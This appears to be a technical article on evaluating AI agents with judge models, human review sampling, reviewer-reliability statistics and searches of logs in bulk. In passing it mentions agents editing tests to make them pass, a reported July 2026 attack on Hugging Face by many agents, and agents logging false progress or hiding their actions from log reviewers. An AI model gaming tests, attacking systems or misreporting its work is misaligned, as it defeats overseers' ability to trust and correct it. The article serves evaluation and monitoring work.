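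Suppose two versions both succeed 60% of the time. The judge passes 28.6% of the old version's failures, as in the earlier example, and 40% of the new version's. It passes 96.6% of successes from both. The new version will then score 0.114 × 0.4, or 4.6 points, higher even though it succeeds no more often. If the evaluator corrects the new version's score with the old version's error rates, the false gain grows to 4.6/(0.966 − 0.286) = 6.7 points, because the correction divides by the difference between the judge's pass rates on successes and on failures.

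Li compared 20 pairs of versions using three judges. Reusing the old correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons less accurate and increased the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The evaluator needs new reviews of the new version, preferably on the same tasks as the old one.

Li also found a case in which the judge, GPT-6 Sol, preferred the agent that did worse according to the final database. In retail customer service, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the database check but 17.8 points above it in the judge's verdicts. The shop's policy forbids calling a tool and answering the customer in the same turn, and Claude did this in every conversation. The database check ignores this rule, but the judge was asked whether the agent followed the policy. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether such a breach counts as a failure before they measure how often a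 judge or human reviewer is wrong.

Li's coding results rely on tests, which can be wrong. When another model re-examined a sample of failed patches that most judges had accepted, it disagreed with the test result for 23% of them. Test errors do not seem to explain why judges accepted stronger agents' failed patches more often, since the disputed share did not rise with the agents' ability.

### Choosing which runs to review

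A simple random sample is the safest choice because every run has the same chance of selection. A stratified sample divides the runs into groups, such as by task type or run length, and draws randomly from each so that a rare but important group gets more than a couple of reviews.

Grouping runs by the judge's verdict gives the same 59.5% estimate as PPI++. People agree with 56 of every 68 passes and overrule 2 of every 32 fails, so the estimate is 0.7 × 56/68 + 0.3 × 2/32. With 140 reviews of passes and 60 of fails, the standard error is about 2.4 points. The best possible split, 157 and 43, lowers the standard error by less than a tenth of a point.

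Uncertainty-based sampling concentrates on the runs where the judge is most likely to be wrong. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) is one such method. The runs it selects are unusual by design, so the evaluator has to weight each review by 1/π_i, where π_i is the chance that run i was selected:

estimate = (1/N) Σ [Ŷ_i + (S_i/π_i)(Y_i − Ŷ_i)]

S_i is 1 if people reviewed the run and 0 otherwise.

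Suppose the judge is unsure about 1,000 of the 10,000 runs. People review 100 of these and 100 of the other 9,000. The human pass rate is 37 points below the judge's in the uncertain group and 7 points below in the confident group. The correct adjustment weights each gap by its group's share of the runs, so it is 0.1 × 37 + 0.9 × 7 = 10 points, which gives 60% again. A plain average of the two gaps would make the adjustment 22 points and the estimate 48%.

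Even with the right weights, this sample is worse than a random one for estimating the success rate. In the table, we assume that the judge wrongly passes 40% and wrongly fails 3% of the uncertain runs, with the same overall error rates as before.

| Reviews of uncertain runs | Reviews of confident runs | Standard error | Judge errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (as in a random sample) | 180 | 2.6 points | 28 |
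| 32 | 168 | 2.5 points | 32 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.0 points | 54 |

The confident runs make up 90% of the total, so small errors there matter more than large errors in the uncertain tenth. Similarly, in Li's simulations with 80 reviewed tasks on SWE-bench, concentrating reviews on tasks where the judge gave the two versions different verdicts produced an interval 15.0 points wide, compared with 14.2 points for tuned random sampling. The 100–100 split is still the best of the three for finding examples of the judge's mistakes to improve its prompt.

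Every run needs some chance of being selected for human review. If nobody reviews the runs where the judge is confident, no weighting can reveal the judge's errors on them. The evaluator also has to record each run's chance of selection, which becomes complicated when each choice depends on earlier reviews. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods for evaluating AI models assume a sampling plan that does not react to earlier answers, and proposes a method for ranking models without this assumption.

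### Combining reviewers of unequal reliability

When several people review the same run, a majority vote treats a careful expert and a hurried beginner equally. Statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an alternative in 1979. It estimates each reviewer's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without needing the correct answers:

1. Take the majority verdict on each run as a first guess.
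2. Using these guesses, estimate how often each reviewer passes successful runs and how often they pass failed ones.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each run succeeded.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

Let p be the overall success rate. For reviewer r, let a_r be the chance of giving the verdict they gave if the run succeeded, and b_r the chance if it failed. The third step is then

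P(success | verdicts) = p Π a_r / [p Π a_r + (1 − p) Π b_r]

Suppose that p is 60%. Anna passes 95% of successful runs and 10% of failed ones, while Ben and Carla each pass 80% and 30%. Anna fails a run that Ben and Carla pass. The product is 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0192 for success and 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0324 for failure, so the run has a 37% chance of being a success, although a majority vote would have passed it.

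The formula assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If Ben and Carla both copied the same model's draft, their two verdicts contain only one opinion, and the chance of success is 18%. The method cannot detect the copying from the verdicts alone, so it would treat their constant agreement as a sign of reliability and might rate Anna as the poor reviewer.

Judge models can serve as additional raters, but they often make the same errors. On SWE-bench, all three of Li's judges tended to favour the new version, and their majority vote was off by 4.3 points on average, compared with 3.8 for single judges. In customer service, some judges favoured one agent and some the other. Requiring three of four judges to accept a conversation reduced the error to 2.7 points for the airline and 0.5 for the shop.

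Estimating reliability also requires several people to review the same runs, which leaves fewer reviews for other runs. An evaluator with 200 reviews could have three people read the same 30 runs and spread the other 110 over different runs.

### Checking a critique instead of the whole log

A judge model can also describe suspected errors in a run, so that people only have to check its claims. Pisupati and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on retail customer-service and data-analysis tasks. Three open-weight judge models read the agents' steps one at a time, without seeing what came later, and wrote a short critique whenever they flagged an error. Three data scientists with more than ten years of experience then read each critique alongside the complete log and marked it as correct, as pointing to the right step for a poor reason, or as a false alarm.

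The dataset contains 1,131 critiques of 225 runs:

| Judge | Critiques | Correct | Right step, poor reason | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

The abstract gives slightly higher figures for the strongest judge, about 88% for identifying the right step and 65% for a fully correct critique. Either way, a developer who acted on the critiques without checking them would often change the right step but fix the wrong problem.

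Qwen3 and the high-effort GPT-OSS look about equally good in the table, but GPT-OSS identified 362 faulty steps and Qwen3 only 216, so Qwen3 must have missed many errors. The number of errors that every judge missed is unknown, because the annotators saw only runs that at least one judge had flagged. An evaluator can measure these misses by having people read a random sample of unflagged runs from beginning to end.

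Checking took about 20 minutes per customer-service run and 30 minutes per data-analysis run, or roughly 80 hours for one pass through the dataset. Pisupati and colleagues did not time the same people without the critiques, so it is unknown how much time the critiques saved. In a small follow-up, they gave 20 correct critiques as examples to a judge that could prompt an agent to retry a step, which raised the agent's score slightly.

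Reviewers may also defer to the draft critiques. The three annotators agreed well on the 15 runs they all reviewed, with an alpha of 0.78, but they had all seen the same critiques, which may have raised their agreement. They did reject a quarter of the critiques and fault the reasoning in another quarter. An evaluator could check for deference by mixing in a few deliberately wrong critiques.

### Feedback from ordinary work

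People who use an agent at work judge its results whenever they merge its code, rewrite it, ask for changes or stop the agent. These signals require no separate review, but they are hard to interpret.

#### Merged and surviving code

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, collected 38,241 conversations with the coding agent OpenHands. They divided the conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request until the agent said it had finished.

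They used two outcomes. The first was whether developers merged the pull request, the proposed change to the project, that contained the segment's code. The second was code survival, the share of the segment's lines that remained in the final merged version. If an agent wrote 200 lines and 150 remained, survival was 75%. Code survival is more specific to the segment, because a merged pull request may contain work from several segments, and later work may have replaced some of it. But only 4% of segments had a survival label, and only 6% had a merge label.

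To learn from the rest, the researchers defined 24 features that a model can recognise in the conversation. Most describe the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the request, and others describe the user's next message, such as a correction or a request to undo the work. OpenAI's o3 labelled the features in every segment without access to the outcomes. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict both the features and whether all of a segment's code would survive.

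Given one segment whose code survived and one whose code did not, both from new conversations, the critic scored the first higher 69% of the time. The figure was 65% without the features, and 45%, slightly worse than guessing, for a critic trained only on benchmark runs. For predicting merges, adding the features lowered the figure from 64% to 58%, so they do not help with every outcome.

The critic was more useful for choosing among several attempts at the same task. On 148 SWE-bench tasks where some of eight attempts succeeded and others failed, it picked a successful attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice and 63.6% for a critic trained without the features. It takes about one second per segment, while o3 takes 17.

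#### Delay, selection and acceptance

Evaluators get better labels if they wait, because a developer may merge code today and only find the bug a month later. But by then, a newer version of the agent may have replaced the one that wrote the code.

The labelled segments are also a biased sample. Suppose 60% of 10,000 segments contain good work. Good work leads to a pull request 8% of the time, and poor work 2% of the time because users usually give up on it. The evaluator gets 480 labels for good segments and 80 for poor ones, so 86% of the labelled work is good. These labels cannot replace the random sample in prediction-powered inference unless the evaluator corrects for the bias. That requires knowing the 8% and 2% rates, which takes human reviews of unlabelled segments.

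Acceptance also doesn't always reflect quality. A team may reject a good change because its plans have changed, or merge a poor one because it is in a hurry. Bad code can stay in a codebase for years if everyone is afraid to change it. Ratings have similar problems, since users may click by accident or respond to a polished first impression.

#### When users interrupt

Anthropic published data in February 2026 on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. This rises to more than 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a summary of the study. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

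The two trends are consistent if people change how they supervise. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, but once they turn approval off, they have to interrupt the agent. Default settings may also explain some of the change, according to The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an apparent reprint of Anthropic's text. Claude Code asks for approval of each action until the user configures it differently.

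An interruption rate therefore depends on who is using the agent. If beginners used one version and experienced users used an identical one, the second would be interrupted nearly twice as often. A fair comparison would assign users to versions at random. The figures also come mostly from short work, with a median turn of 45 seconds, so they are weak evidence of how often people would notice a problem in an overnight run.

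Interruptions are still a good place to look for errors. An evaluator could review a random sample of interrupted turns to estimate how often the agent was wrong and how often the user had changed their mind.

### Searching logs in bulk

Large collections of logs are now far too big for people to read. Anthropic based one study on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Reviewing each session for only ten minutes would take about 67,000 hours.

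Docent and Inspect Scout are tools for searching collections of logs. Docent comes from the research organisation Transluce, and Inspect Scout works with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. The user describes a behaviour in words, such as "the agent edits the tests to make them pass". A language model reads every log and returns the passages that seem to match, and a person checks them. This suits questions that nobody thought of when designing the evaluation, because the user can search old logs again with a new description.

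Suppose the behaviour occurs in 100 of 10,000 runs, and the search finds 90% of these but also flags 2% of the others. It returns 90 real cases and 198 false alarms. A person who checks all 288 will have 90 confirmed examples after reading less than 3% of the runs.

Showing that a behaviour is absent is much harder. The search missed ten cases among the 9,712 runs it did not flag. People who read 200 of those runs at random will most likely find none of the ten, but that result is also compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5%, or 146 missed cases. For a rare and serious behaviour, the evaluator should also plant known examples in the logs and measure how many the search finds.

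Agents that read other agents' logs also need to be evaluated, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in a summary of their 2026 review, *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*. Their example is the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators used other agents to search for harmful actions, and acknowledged that this approach had its own limitations and biases.

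What agents say about their work might also bias a model that reads their logs. Li tested one form of this by showing judges a coding agent's patch with and without its final message, in random order. Adding the message changed the acceptance of failed patches by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and no change was statistically significant. This is reassuring about short closing messages, but the test did not cover agents that spend hours recording false progress in their notes or deliberately hide what they did.

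Chen and colleagues point out that the leading AI companies now release summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the original text, which also limits the search.
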